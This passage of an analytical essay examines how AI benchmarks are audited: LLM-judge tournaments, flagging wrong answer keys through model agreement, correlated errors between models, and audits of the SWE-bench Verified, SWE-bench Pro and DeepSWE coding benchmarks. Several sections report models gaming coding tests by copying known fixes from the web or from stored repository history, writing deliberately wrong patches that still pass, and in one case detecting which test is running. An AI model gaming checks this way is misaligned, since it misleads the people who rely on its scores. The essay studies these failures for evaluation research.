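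Neither the method nor this validation uses human labels. People wrote the original benchmark tasks and the fixed principles, but nobody graded a sample of the comparisons. GPT-5.5 judges the tournament, revises the checklist as meta-judge, and judges the full set of comparisons used as the standard. The high correlations therefore show that the tournament closely approximates GPT-5.5's own ranking with fewer comparisons. Even the agreement on winners is less impressive than it looks, because if a judge's preferences are consistent, its favourite answer wins any knockout tournament.

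The comparisons also share any position bias, because with exactly 28 calls for 28 pairs, each pair appears in only one order. Self-preference could go unnoticed too. Each of the four groups includes at least one OpenAI model, so if GPT-5.5 favours OpenAI models, it can do so in both the tournament and the standard.

The benchmarks' own answer keys and tests provide one check that doesn't depend on GPT-5.5. On GSM8K, the ranking by correct final answers had a correlation of −0.57 with the ranking from all 28 comparisons. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 judges badly, because the eight models had nearly equal scores, and two unrelated rankings of eight models would correlate this strongly, in either direction, about one time in seven. GPT-5.5 also considered clarity, completeness and the soundness of the reasoning, not just correctness. Still, the ranking from its comparisons may reflect a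 preference for certain explanations rather than mathematical ability.

Repeated runs can't settle this question. Four full runs on HumanEval had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another. That is good evidence of reliability, but a biased judge can be just as consistent. Chen, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that SEAL depends on the reliability of its judge, and that a wider spread of scores doesn't make a ranking valid. A direct test would have experts compare a random sample of the answer pairs without knowing which models wrote them. If the experts agreed with GPT-5.5 no more often than chance on the close pairs, the extra detail in the ranking would be worthless, even if it were stable across runs.

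## Finding wrong answer keys by asking models

A benchmark counts a model as wrong whenever its answer differs from the answer key. But if several models give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key may be wrong. Researchers therefore audit keys by having several models answer every item and sending a reviewer the items on which the models agree with one another but not with the key. This takes little extra work because the answers usually exist already, since developers collect them each time they run a benchmark.

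In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), models answered 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams, and the researchers flagged every question where at most one model's answer matched the key. They checked the flagged keys against the original exam materials and confirmed two errors, both among the 25 questions from a high-school exam. One of the wrong keys listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The other flagged questions were difficult or depended on an image or another question.

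Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) sorts problem questions into those that are ambiguous, those with wrong keys, and those with grading faults, such as a program that rejects "4.00" when the key is 4. Capable models can agree on an answer and be marked wrong in all three cases, so a flag doesn't show which fault a question has.

When weaker models do better on an item than stronger ones (negative discrimination), its answer key may be wrong. If every model fails the item, discrimination can't help detect a wrong key, but the models' agreement on a different answer may still reveal it.

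### Twelve models against the MMLU key

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder applied the method to MMLU in a preprint dated 1 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions. On 69 of these, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key.

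Human reviewers had already found the key wrong in 34 of the 69 disputes when they rechecked 5,700 MMLU questions for MMLU-Redux, a dataset introduced in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024). Yue and Vance found 29 more wrong keys among the other 35 disputes and left six unresolved. The key was wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and the experts' answer to the other matched neither the key nor the models' answer.

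One question was what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models are right, because GDP counts only domestic production. The import lowers net exports, but the buyer's spending raises another part of GDP by the same amount.

The 34 older corrections are the stronger evidence, since the MMLU-Redux reviewers made them two years before this comparison and can't have been influenced by it. A reviewer who knows that twelve models reject a key may be more inclined to reject it too. Still, even if all six unresolved keys turn out to be right, 91% of the flagged keys were wrong.

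The method missed most of the wrong keys people had found. The 5,406 questions included 85 whose keys MMLU-Redux had corrected, and the models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of those keys, or 40%. If the models catch 40% of all wrong keys, the 63 they caught would be part of a total of about 158, or 2.9% of the questions. The true number may well be higher, because errors that people have noticed are probably easier for models to notice too. *Are We Done with MMLU?* estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions have an error of some kind, a broader category than wrong keys.

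A question is not flagged if even one model gives a different answer from the others. If auditors required only ten of the twelve models to agree, they would catch more wrong keys but would also have to review more correct ones. No threshold helps when the models give the same wrong answer as the key, either because they have memorised it or because they make the same mistake as the person who wrote it.

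*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) describes this problem in a different task, in which four AI systems searched company filings for certain loan conditions. About 5% of the filings in which all four systems found nothing did contain such a condition. Other models supplied most of the labels used for this estimate, though the author checked some by hand. The paper recommends that experts label a sample of the cases on which the systems agree, because the systems' outputs alone cannot reveal an error they all make.

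The 69 disputed MMLU questions can't have changed the ranking of the twelve models, because every model lost the same points on them. The 61 questions where the models were right and the key was wrong lowered each score by 1.1 percentage points. That matters when comparing the models with humans, or with another model that had memorised the faulty key.

### How much agreement proves

How far a flag should be trusted depends on how often models also agree against a sound key. Let w be the share of keys that are wrong. Let d be the chance that the models agree on one non-key answer when the key is wrong, and s the chance that they do so when the key is right. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged key is wrong is:

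P(wrong | flagged) = w·d / (w·d + (1 − w)·s)

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions with four options each, and 5% of its answer keys are wrong (all numbers here are invented). If three models agree on the same non-key answer for 60% of the questions with wrong keys, they flag 300 of the 500 wrong keys.

Suppose also that each model gets 10% of the sound questions wrong, independently of the others, and is then equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options. The chance that all three models pick the same wrong option is 3 × (0.1/3)³, or about one in 9,000, so they flag about one of the 9,500 sound keys. Of the 301 flags, 300 (more than 99%) point to a wrong key.

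Now suppose the models share some misconceptions, so all three give the same wrong answer on 2% of the sound questions. Each model can still have an error rate of 10%, but the three now flag 190 sound keys. Only 300 of the 490 flagged keys, or 61%, are wrong.

If the models' errors are independent, a fourth model would cut the number of false flags by a factor of 30, but it might not help at all with shared misconceptions. The share of correct flags also depends on how many keys were wrong to begin with. If only 1% are wrong and shared errors still affect 2% of sound questions, the models flag 60 wrong keys and 198 sound ones, so only 23% of flags are right. Auditing a benchmark that someone has already cleaned will therefore produce a larger share of false alarms.

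The MMLU results allow a rough estimate of s. The models unanimously disagreed with at most six of roughly 5,250 sound keys, or about 0.1%, far below the 2% in the example. But Yue and Vance required twelve models to agree, not three, and recent models make few mistakes on MMLU. On a harder benchmark, models would make more mistakes and could share more of them.

*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports two questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, on which all seven model runs chose the same option and it differed from the answer key. The paper treats this agreement as a reason to review the key, not as evidence that the key is wrong. A hand check of three suspicious questions found independent support for a wrong key in only one case. Another question was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice.

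### How often models make the same mistakes

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims. If the two models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability that both accept it is:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If each model accepts 10% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.3, both will accept the same 3.7% of false claims, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

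Auditors often choose models from different developers to avoid shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this approach with 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers called probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors had a correlation of 0.26 in mixed-family pairs and 0.36 in same-family pairs. But mixed-family pairs still jointly accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs, and with another type of probe they did slightly worse than same-family pairs. This is because lower correlation shrinks only the second term of the formula, and a less accurate partner can cancel the gain.

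Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. A model that accepts both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72" must be wrong about one of them, so two models that accept both statements share an error. But if both models accept only the false statement, their verdicts are consistent and this check misses the error. Counting contradictions therefore gives a minimum for shared error, which can be far below the true amount.

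*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both missed a question, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers. The models accurate enough to check a difficult answer key may therefore also be the most likely to share a mistake.

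Wrong answer keys, which key audits are meant to fix, make shared error look more common in these figures than it is. When a key is wrong and two models both give the true answer, the leaderboard records two matching errors. The effect is larger among accurate models because they find the true answer more often.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines how much wrong answer keys contribute to the errors models share on Fermi questions, which ask for rough numerical estimates. The average errors of two models on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. An audit marked 5.5% of the answer keys as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so bad keys were not the main cause of the shared error.

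The same study suggests that extra models can add little. Errors in individual answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591. If the errors in n answers all correlate at r, the answers carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent answers, so 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. The study used small models, and stronger ones may differ.

In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) extended a widely used evaluation toolkit to automatically flag image questions where models agree on an answer that differs from the key. They ran three fairly small models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions. On 134 questions (8.9%), all the readable answers chose the same option, and it differed from the key. When two models both disagreed with the key, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of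 the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the answers between questions.

Degtiarev and colleagues therefore call the 134 questions candidates and leave the decision to human reviewers. The flags were most common for questions about fine visual detail, at 14.4%, and less than half as common for mathematics and reasoning. Either careless labelling of the images or poor vision in all three models could explain this. The count also depends on how the software handles the models' answers. An earlier version of the software sometimes filled them in from the answer key, and fixing that mistake multiplied the number of unanimous conflicts by eleven.

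Agreement is even harder to interpret when the correct label is a matter of judgment. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 read transcripts of online mathematics tutoring and diagnose why a student had gone wrong. The possible labels included a conceptual gap, a slip in carrying out the right method, and too little information to tell. The standard for judging the models' answers was 100 labels that two researchers had agreed on without seeing the models' choices.

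The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance. The models scored 0.755 to 0.781 with one another but only 0.524 to 0.597 with the human labels. All three tended to diagnose conceptual gaps too often. If those 100 human labels were an answer key, an audit based on agreement among the models would flag many of them because of this shared bias.

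The human labels are also open to doubt. Before discussing their disagreements, the two researchers differed on 29 of the 100 cases and had a kappa of only 0.588. The models agreed with the final labels about as well as the researchers had first agreed with each other. The models also worked from the same instructions and 17 examples, which may have pushed them towards one interpretation.

### When a model is "unanimously wrong"

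Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied how often a model's repeated answers agree but are wrong. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, answered each medical question eight times. On MedQA, which uses questions from the US medical licensing exam, all eight answers agreed on 746 questions. The key had a different answer for 100 of these, or 13.4%. On harder, expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers differed from the key.

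A single false belief can produce all eight answers from one model, so they are weaker evidence than eight answers from different models. Larger models also repeat wrong answers. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tested four recent models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on each question with the options in eight different orders. When a model chose the same answer all eight times, that answer still differed from the benchmark's key in 18% to 22% of cases. A preference for a particular position can't explain those mismatches. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that models from different providers also shared confident errors on difficult science and mathematics questions more often than chance would predict.

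In all these studies, "wrong" means different from the key, so some of the unanimous errors may be correct answers to questions with bad keys. For MedQA, results from stronger models give a rough idea of how many. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested models on medical questions that included the 1,273 in the MedQA test set. Their best model on MedQA, Qwen 3.7 Plus, differed from the key on only 68 of these. If Wang and colleagues used the same 1,273 questions, as their totals suggest, Qwen 3.7 Plus must have matched the key on at least 32 of the 100 questions that the small model got "unanimously wrong".

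The number of real mistakes is probably much higher than 32, since there were only 12 MedQA questions that all twelve models in the main comparison missed. Memorisation could hide a few wrong keys. Given only the answer options from three of the benchmarks, Qwen 3.7 Plus could reconstruct 27% of the questions, so it may have been trained on some of them and their keys. Even so, most of the small model's unanimous errors on MedQA are probably real mistakes rather than the result of wrong keys.

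Wang and colleagues also showed the model evidence against its unanimous answers. It abandoned 14.0% to 26.5% of the answers that differed from the key, but only 3.3% to 5.5% of those that matched it. An auditor could use this test to decide which disputes to review first. The test could not settle them, because the model also kept most of the answers counted as wrong.

### An audit of medical keys by Claude

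Nananukul and Kejriwal then used a model to examine the keys directly. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 612 of the medical questions without seeing how other models had answered. It first chose its own answer, then rated the key. A second reviewer, also a model, received instructions to defend the published key, and a flag stood only if this reviewer rejected the key too. Of Claude's 136 flags, 125 survived:

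| Questions reviewed | Number | Flags upheld | Key wrong or outdated | Another answer equally good | Question ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four leading models disagree | 445 | 60 | 6 | 15 | 39 |
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 65 | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| All twelve models solved | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reviewers rated only 22 of the 125 keys as plainly wrong and another three as outdated. Most of the flags concern questions with more than one defensible answer. Agreement among the models predicted the reviewers' flags fairly well. On 94 of the 107 questions that all twelve models missed, at least eight models chose the same non-key answer, and 59 of those 94 have an upheld flag. But models both raised and judged the doubts here.

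Claude flagged none of the 60 solved questions, which suggests that it doesn't reject keys at random. This is weaker evidence that those keys are right, since Claude may make the same mistakes as the twelve other models. Even if all its verdicts are correct, finding no wrong keys in a random sample of 60 is compatible with an error rate of up to 5%, or about 70 of the 1,448 questions that every model solved.

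When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the 125 flagged questions, every model's accuracy rose by two to three percentage points, but the ranking hardly changed. A large change was unlikely because all twelve models had missed 65 of the removed questions, and the other 60 are only 2% of the test. DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro had been tied at 86.83%, and Flash moved ahead, 89.87% to 89.56%. The published percentages imply that Pro had matched the key on about 28 of those 60 questions and Flash on about 19, so Pro lost more correct answers when they were removed.

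This supports the view that rankings can survive wrong keys, but the audit left out more than 1,000 questions that could affect the order. On these questions, the four leading models agreed and at least one weaker model gave a different answer. In some cases, the leading models may have disagreed with the key while a weaker one matched it. A wrong key distorts a ranking most when this happens, because the stronger models lose a point and the weaker one gains a point.

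### Who could settle a disputed key

Nananukul and Kejriwal say the flagged questions need review, and have released them for clinicians to examine. The only human opinion on the keys so far came from a veterinarian they hired to check a model judge's grading of 50 answers. The veterinarian noted two keys that looked wrong.

Clinicians could settle only some of the disputes. Some questions from an Indian medical entrance exam have garbled answer options, such as "All buccal cusp are fo same size", and for these the original exam paper would be more useful than a medical opinion. If the dispute is about a diagnosis or treatment, a clinician can consult current guidelines, ideally without knowing which answer the key or the models chose.

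Other disputes depend on the benchmark's conventions. PubMedQA asks models to answer a research question with "yes", "no" or "maybe" after reading a study's abstract. One item asks whether counting ovarian follicles predicts the outcome of fertility treatment better than age and hormone levels do. The keyed answer is "maybe", but all twelve models answered "yes". Experts who agree on every medical detail could still disagree about how much uncertainty makes the answer "maybe" rather than "yes". Only the benchmark's developers can state the rule they meant to apply, and if they had none, they should accept both answers or drop the question.

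Reviewing the flagged questions need not take long. The two researchers in the tutoring study resolved their 29 disputes in about 90 minutes. At that pace, two clinicians could get through the 125 medical flags in about six and a half hours, though checking guidelines would take longer. They should also review a random sample of unflagged questions, which could reveal wrong keys that all the models accept. These should be mixed in with the flagged questions so that the clinicians can't tell which are which.

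## What successive audits found in coding benchmarks

A computer can run a program and record what it does, so many coding benchmarks use software tests as their verifier and need no model judge. Someone still has to write the tests, and a test can reject a working program or accept a faulty one. In February 2026 OpenAI told developers to stop relying on the best-known coding benchmark, partly because of such faults, and recommended a replacement. Five months later it found similar faults in the replacement and withdrew the recommendation.

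### From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench appeared in 2023, with tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task begins with a bug report or feature request that the project's developers have already dealt with. A model receives the report or request, along with the code as it was before the developers' fix, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code). The verifier then runs two sets of hidden tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if its patch passes every test.

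This design requires little new work because the developers have already written the report, the fix and the tests. But they wrote the tests to check one particular fix, so some tests reject other fixes that work equally well. Some reports were also too vague to convey what the tests required, and some tests could fail because of the operating system or Python version.

OpenAI uses SWE-bench scores in its risk assessments, according to its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. Impossible tasks would make a model look less capable, and so less risky, than it was. The company therefore worked with software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three judging each one independently. In August 2024, it released SWE-bench Verified, which contains the 500 tasks that passed the review.

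### Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

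In 49 of these tasks the tests were too strict, because they required details of the original fix that don't affect whether the program works. One task is to change pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, so that it uses type information when it draws diagrams. The original fix added a function called "get_annotation", which the hidden tests import but the task description never mentions. A patch that does the same job with a differently named function fails before the tests check its behaviour.

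In another 26 tasks, the tests check for functions that the description doesn't specify. For example, a task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover the three bugs that the original developers fixed together. The remaining seven tasks have other flaws.

The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, and the best model was failing 19.1%. But a model can still solve some flawed tasks, so they may not account for nearly all of the remaining failures. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. A model that scores 80% fails 100 tasks. If it passed 31 of the 82 flawed ones, flaws can explain at most 51 of those failures.

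The number of flawed tasks is probably higher than 82, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. o3 reliably solved most of those, so their tests are less likely to be too strict, but they could easily be too lenient.

### Evidence that models had seen the fixes

OpenAI attributes some of the 31 surprising successes to contamination. In one task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, and a guess that the hidden tests would check for it. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass strict tests like these, even though a fair reader of the task couldn't know what they require.

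To see how widespread memorisation was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 was given the official fix and had 15 turns to draw out details that the other model could only have memorised. One model judge rated the answers, another checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much, and people reviewed the strongest examples that OpenAI published. All three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, had memorised details of at least some tasks, though OpenAI doesn't report how many.

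Some of the published examples are more convincing than others. Gemini received only the identifier of a Django task, which consists of the project's name and a number, yet it reproduced details of the task's description and fix. It must have learned these details in training.

GPT-5.2 received the identifier of another task and part of a sentence from its description, and wrote out a fix whose main change is two lines long. Memory probably helped, since it also named the right class and method. But a model can sometimes work out such a short fix for itself, because when a fix is small, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the fix itself. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for patches that would pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the problem. Although Rajan didn't show it the official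 fixes, 28 of its 91 passing patches were identical to them apart from formatting and other trivial differences.

Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines of code and a comment from a task in the astronomy library Astropy. The official fix deletes those lines, so they were in the public code before the fix. Claude may have memorised the old file and never seen the fix. Memorising the old file would hardly raise its score, because the benchmark gives that file to every model.

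*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites further evidence of contamination in two older programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Riddell, Ni and Cohan found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the tasks most similar to the training data and those least similar to it. Some of that gap may have another cause, since common kinds of problem are also easier to learn. Ganhotra also points out that developers now attach warnings about memorisation to their own scores, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5.5 and Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.7.

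### The case against SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, built by Scale AI. Pro's public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. People added written requirements to each task to make the descriptions match the tests better. OpenAI searched for memorised material and found less in Pro than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete Pro fix word for word.

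The next day, an independent critic who had used Claude to audit 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks urged developers not to switch. Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* describes a similar model-assisted audit of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0. The most common fault Claude reported in the Pro tasks was lenient tests. One task requires that people be able to join an online forum with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply one. Claude also found a task whose tests would fail a correct patch. A bug had made the program's "is not one of" rule work exactly like its "is one of" rule, and the tests still expected the wrong answers.

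In July 2026 OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first examined each task's description and tests, along with models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 of Pro's 731 tasks. Two reviews of those 286 followed. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review confirmed 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers judged each task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of Pro is broken, a figure between the two results.

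The faults resembled those in SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task in which the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two.

Both reviews covered the same 286 tasks, so they must have agreed that at least 163 were broken (200 + 249 − 286), or 22% of the benchmark. They agreed less about what was wrong. When the agents' review assigned a fault to a category, the engineers' judgments overlapped with it in 74% of cases. This agreement was not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their own opinion of a task and before choosing a label.

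A bigger weakness is that neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had passed. If 5% of those are also broken, the total rises by 22 tasks, or 3 percentage points. The engineers also had no unflagged tasks for comparison. For all 286 flagged tasks, their most common label was something other than "not broken". This could mean the filter was very accurate, or that engineers who look hard for a fault usually find one.

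The choice of tasks may also explain why OpenAI found fewer lenient tests than Claude did. OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, whereas the earlier audit took tasks at random. Failed attempts can expose a test that is too strict, because capable models repeatedly fail it with code that seems to work, but a pass on a lenient test gives nobody a reason to look closer. On the other hand, OpenAI had engineers review its flags, and a single model can mistake a sensible test for a lenient one.

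### How a model can pass broken tasks

The best score on the public part of Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would give a model a score of only 70%. The model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed broken tasks making up at least 10.3% of the total, or about 75 tasks. That minimum is 7.7% using the agents' count of broken tasks and 14.4% using the engineers' count.

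Lenient tests explain some of these passes. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe a task from Flipt, a program that switches software features on and off. The model has to add a cache, which stores data so that the program can fetch it again quickly. The tests check only what happens when the cache runs into an error, so a patch passes even if its cache never saves or finds anything. OpenAI's agents identified weak tests like these as the main fault in 4.1% of Pro's tasks, and the engineers did so in 9.4%. If the engineers are right and the best model passed all the tasks they identified, those tasks account for most of the 10.3%.

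Models can also guess an unstated detail, perhaps from a naming pattern in the surrounding code, or remember it from training. Or they can look up the answer. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Cursor, a coding software company, had an AI agent read the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on Pro. According to the agent, the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful attempts, usually from the public web and sometimes from the project's stored history, which the benchmark had left on the test computer.

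Cursor then removed the history, restricted internet access and ran the benchmark again. Claude's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. This second result doesn't depend on a model's judgment of what counts as retrieval. Claude had copied fixes on about 55% of all tasks (63% of 87.1%) but lost only 14 points when it couldn't copy, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of the copied tasks by itself.

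Dan and colleagues at Scale AI similarly found that a leading model had copied solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked the site, the model still solved 237 of those tasks. They also cite a separate repair of the benchmark in which blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes, so random variation between runs can't explain most of the loss.

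Cursor has its own benchmark based on private code, the kind of design Jain recommends. But the study's largest drop, from 74.7% to 54.0%, was for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, which makes it less likely that the company shaped the results to suit itself.

### Repairing Pro

By October 2026 Scale AI had repaired its benchmark with the company Reflection AI. Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89, so they changed or removed 66% of the benchmark. More than half of those 480 tasks had faults in the verifier or the test computer. For example, some verifiers ran every test in a large project and could run out of memory. Another 21 tasks had miscellaneous changes. The other 212 had faults such as missing requirements, contradictory instructions or weak tests. They made up 29% of the benchmark, close to OpenAI's figure of 30%.

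The similarity to OpenAI's estimate is encouraging, but the two audits may have flagged different tasks. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so nobody outside OpenAI can compare the lists. Dan and colleagues also made many of their changes as a precaution in a final review. Of the 119 repairs for missing requirements, only 25 addressed a fault that engineers had confirmed earlier.

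Models also did much of the searching for flaws in coding benchmarks. In the last round of audits, one model compared the instructions with the tests, another examined failed attempts, and together they flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging these flags, about two hours per task. They had to cite the exact line that supported each decision, and they rejected the flags on 45 tasks. On 26 of those, a model had wrongly claimed that the instructions gave away the solution.

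For each corrected instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the official fix wrote a solution from the new text. The team kept the correction only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This tests the instruction better than having another person read it, because a reader may not notice a missing detail until they have to write the code.

Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version, which suggests that capable models had few real failures left on Pro. This score may be slightly inflated, because Dan and colleagues looked for faults using failed attempts by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They were therefore more likely to notice an unfair test if one of these models failed it than if only another company's model did. The engineers repaired or removed the tasks with confirmed faults before the two models took the cleaned test. Fable 5.1, which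 was not part of this search, scores 99.1%, so any advantage is small at the top of the table.

The repair did less to fix lenient tests. Engineers discarded tasks whose tests were plainly insufficient, but with one exception they didn't write new tests. Rajan sampled 100 tasks from the repaired benchmark and had a model try to pass each one with a wrong patch, which it did on 23.

Rajan confirms such cases by running code where possible. On SWE-bench Verified, a script feeds the same inputs to the official fix and the suspect patch, then compares the results. One of the wrong patches for an Astropy task detected which test was running and behaved differently for it. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, the tests for 22.4% of 49 tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the official fix. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 57.8%. The tests had not changed, so a count of lenient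 tests depends on how hard someone tries to fool them. Some of the differences may be harmless. With Sonnet 5.5, only 21.8% of tasks had a patch that behaved differently on a case mentioned in the bug report.

The tests can also miss ordinary mistakes by models that aren't trying to fool them, which is most models. *SWE-ABS* (2026) examined 100 patches that passed the original SWE-bench tests but failed a stronger set. Nearly half had faulty logic that happened to work on the tested cases, and 29% fixed the main case but missed related ones. Even a patch that behaves correctly may not meet the standard in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which is that a project's maintainers would accept the code.

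### DeepSWE and its auditors

Two months before OpenAI gave up on Pro, the startup Datacurve released a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE has 113 tasks across 91 open-source projects. Datacurve's task writers invented the tasks instead of taking them from past fixes, so no official solution existed online when the benchmark appeared. They also wrote the tests by hand to check what a program does, regardless of its internal design.

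According to VentureBeat, Datacurve compared the verifiers of Pro and DeepSWE. It picked 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on every task, and had a model judge whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat writes that Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. For DeepSWE, the figures were 1.1% and 0.3%.

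This wording could mean that the tests rejected 24% of the correct patches, or that 24% of all patches were correct ones that the tests rejected. The rest of the article points to the second reading. It says that about a third of all reviewed trials (32%) had wrong verdicts, which is roughly the sum of 24% and 8.5%. If 24% and 8.5% were the error rates on correct and wrong patches, the overall error rate would have to lie between them.

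The figures are less precise than 900 trials per benchmark would suggest, because the trials cover only 30 tasks. If a test requires a specific function name, it can reject most of the 30 patches for that task. In the extreme case, where the patches for each task are either all graded correctly or all graded incorrectly, the 24% figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The judge can also be wrong. In one of Rajan's experiments, a model judge decided whether a new test would catch a particular wrong patch. Running the code contradicted 16 of the 42 verdicts that could be checked this way, even after Rajan had removed tests that failed on the official fix.

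Datacurve also had a commercial interest in a result that favoured its own benchmark. It published the tasks and the records of all attempts, so others can check its work.

Within days, June Kim ran the official solution to each DeepSWE task through the task's own verifier (*Auditing DeepSWE*, 2026). All 113 failed at first because the test computer lacked a piece of software. After Kim installed it, all but four passed. Those four failed again when Kim ran them alone. The cause could be a faulty task, a test that sometimes fails at random, or a change in other software that the task depends on.

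This check cost less than a dollar and required no judgment from a person or a model, but it can detect only contradictions between the solution and the tests. The pylint task with the unmentioned function name would pass because the official fix uses that name. The Flipt cache task would also pass because a complete solution satisfies even a weak test.

A revised edition followed in June, which accounted for changes in outside software and dropped some unreliable tests. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports that most results stayed within a few points of the old ones and that the order at the top didn't change. Some models lower down switched places. GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting had led GPT-5.5 at medium effort by 56% to 48%, but in the new edition it trailed by 52% to 54%. Some of that movement may be chance, since each model works on only 113 tasks.

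Rajan later tried to fool DeepSWE's tests as well, and succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks. But Rajan also had models review 1,344 patches that had passed on the public leaderboard, and the reviewing models judged only 12 (0.9%) to be wrong. The share of tasks that can be fooled is therefore a poor measure of how often models get undeserved credit in normal use.

### How misgrading shrinks the gaps between models

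Suppose a model truly solves a share p of the tasks. The verifier fails a share FN of its correct solutions and passes a share FP of its wrong ones. Its observed score is then:

Observed score = p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP = FP + p(1 − FN − FP)

If FN and FP are the same for two models, the first term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

Observed gap = true gap × (1 − FN − FP)

If a benchmark rejects 10% of correct solutions and accepts 5% of incorrect ones, models that actually solve 70% and 50% of the tasks will score 64.5% and 47.5%. The better model still leads, but by 17 points instead of 20.

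The formula needs error rates among correct and among wrong solutions, so Datacurve's figures for Pro, which are shares of all trials, have to be converted first. That requires the share of trials that passed. Suppose it was half:

| Per 100 trials | Judge: correct | Judge: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 41.5 | 8.5 | 50 |
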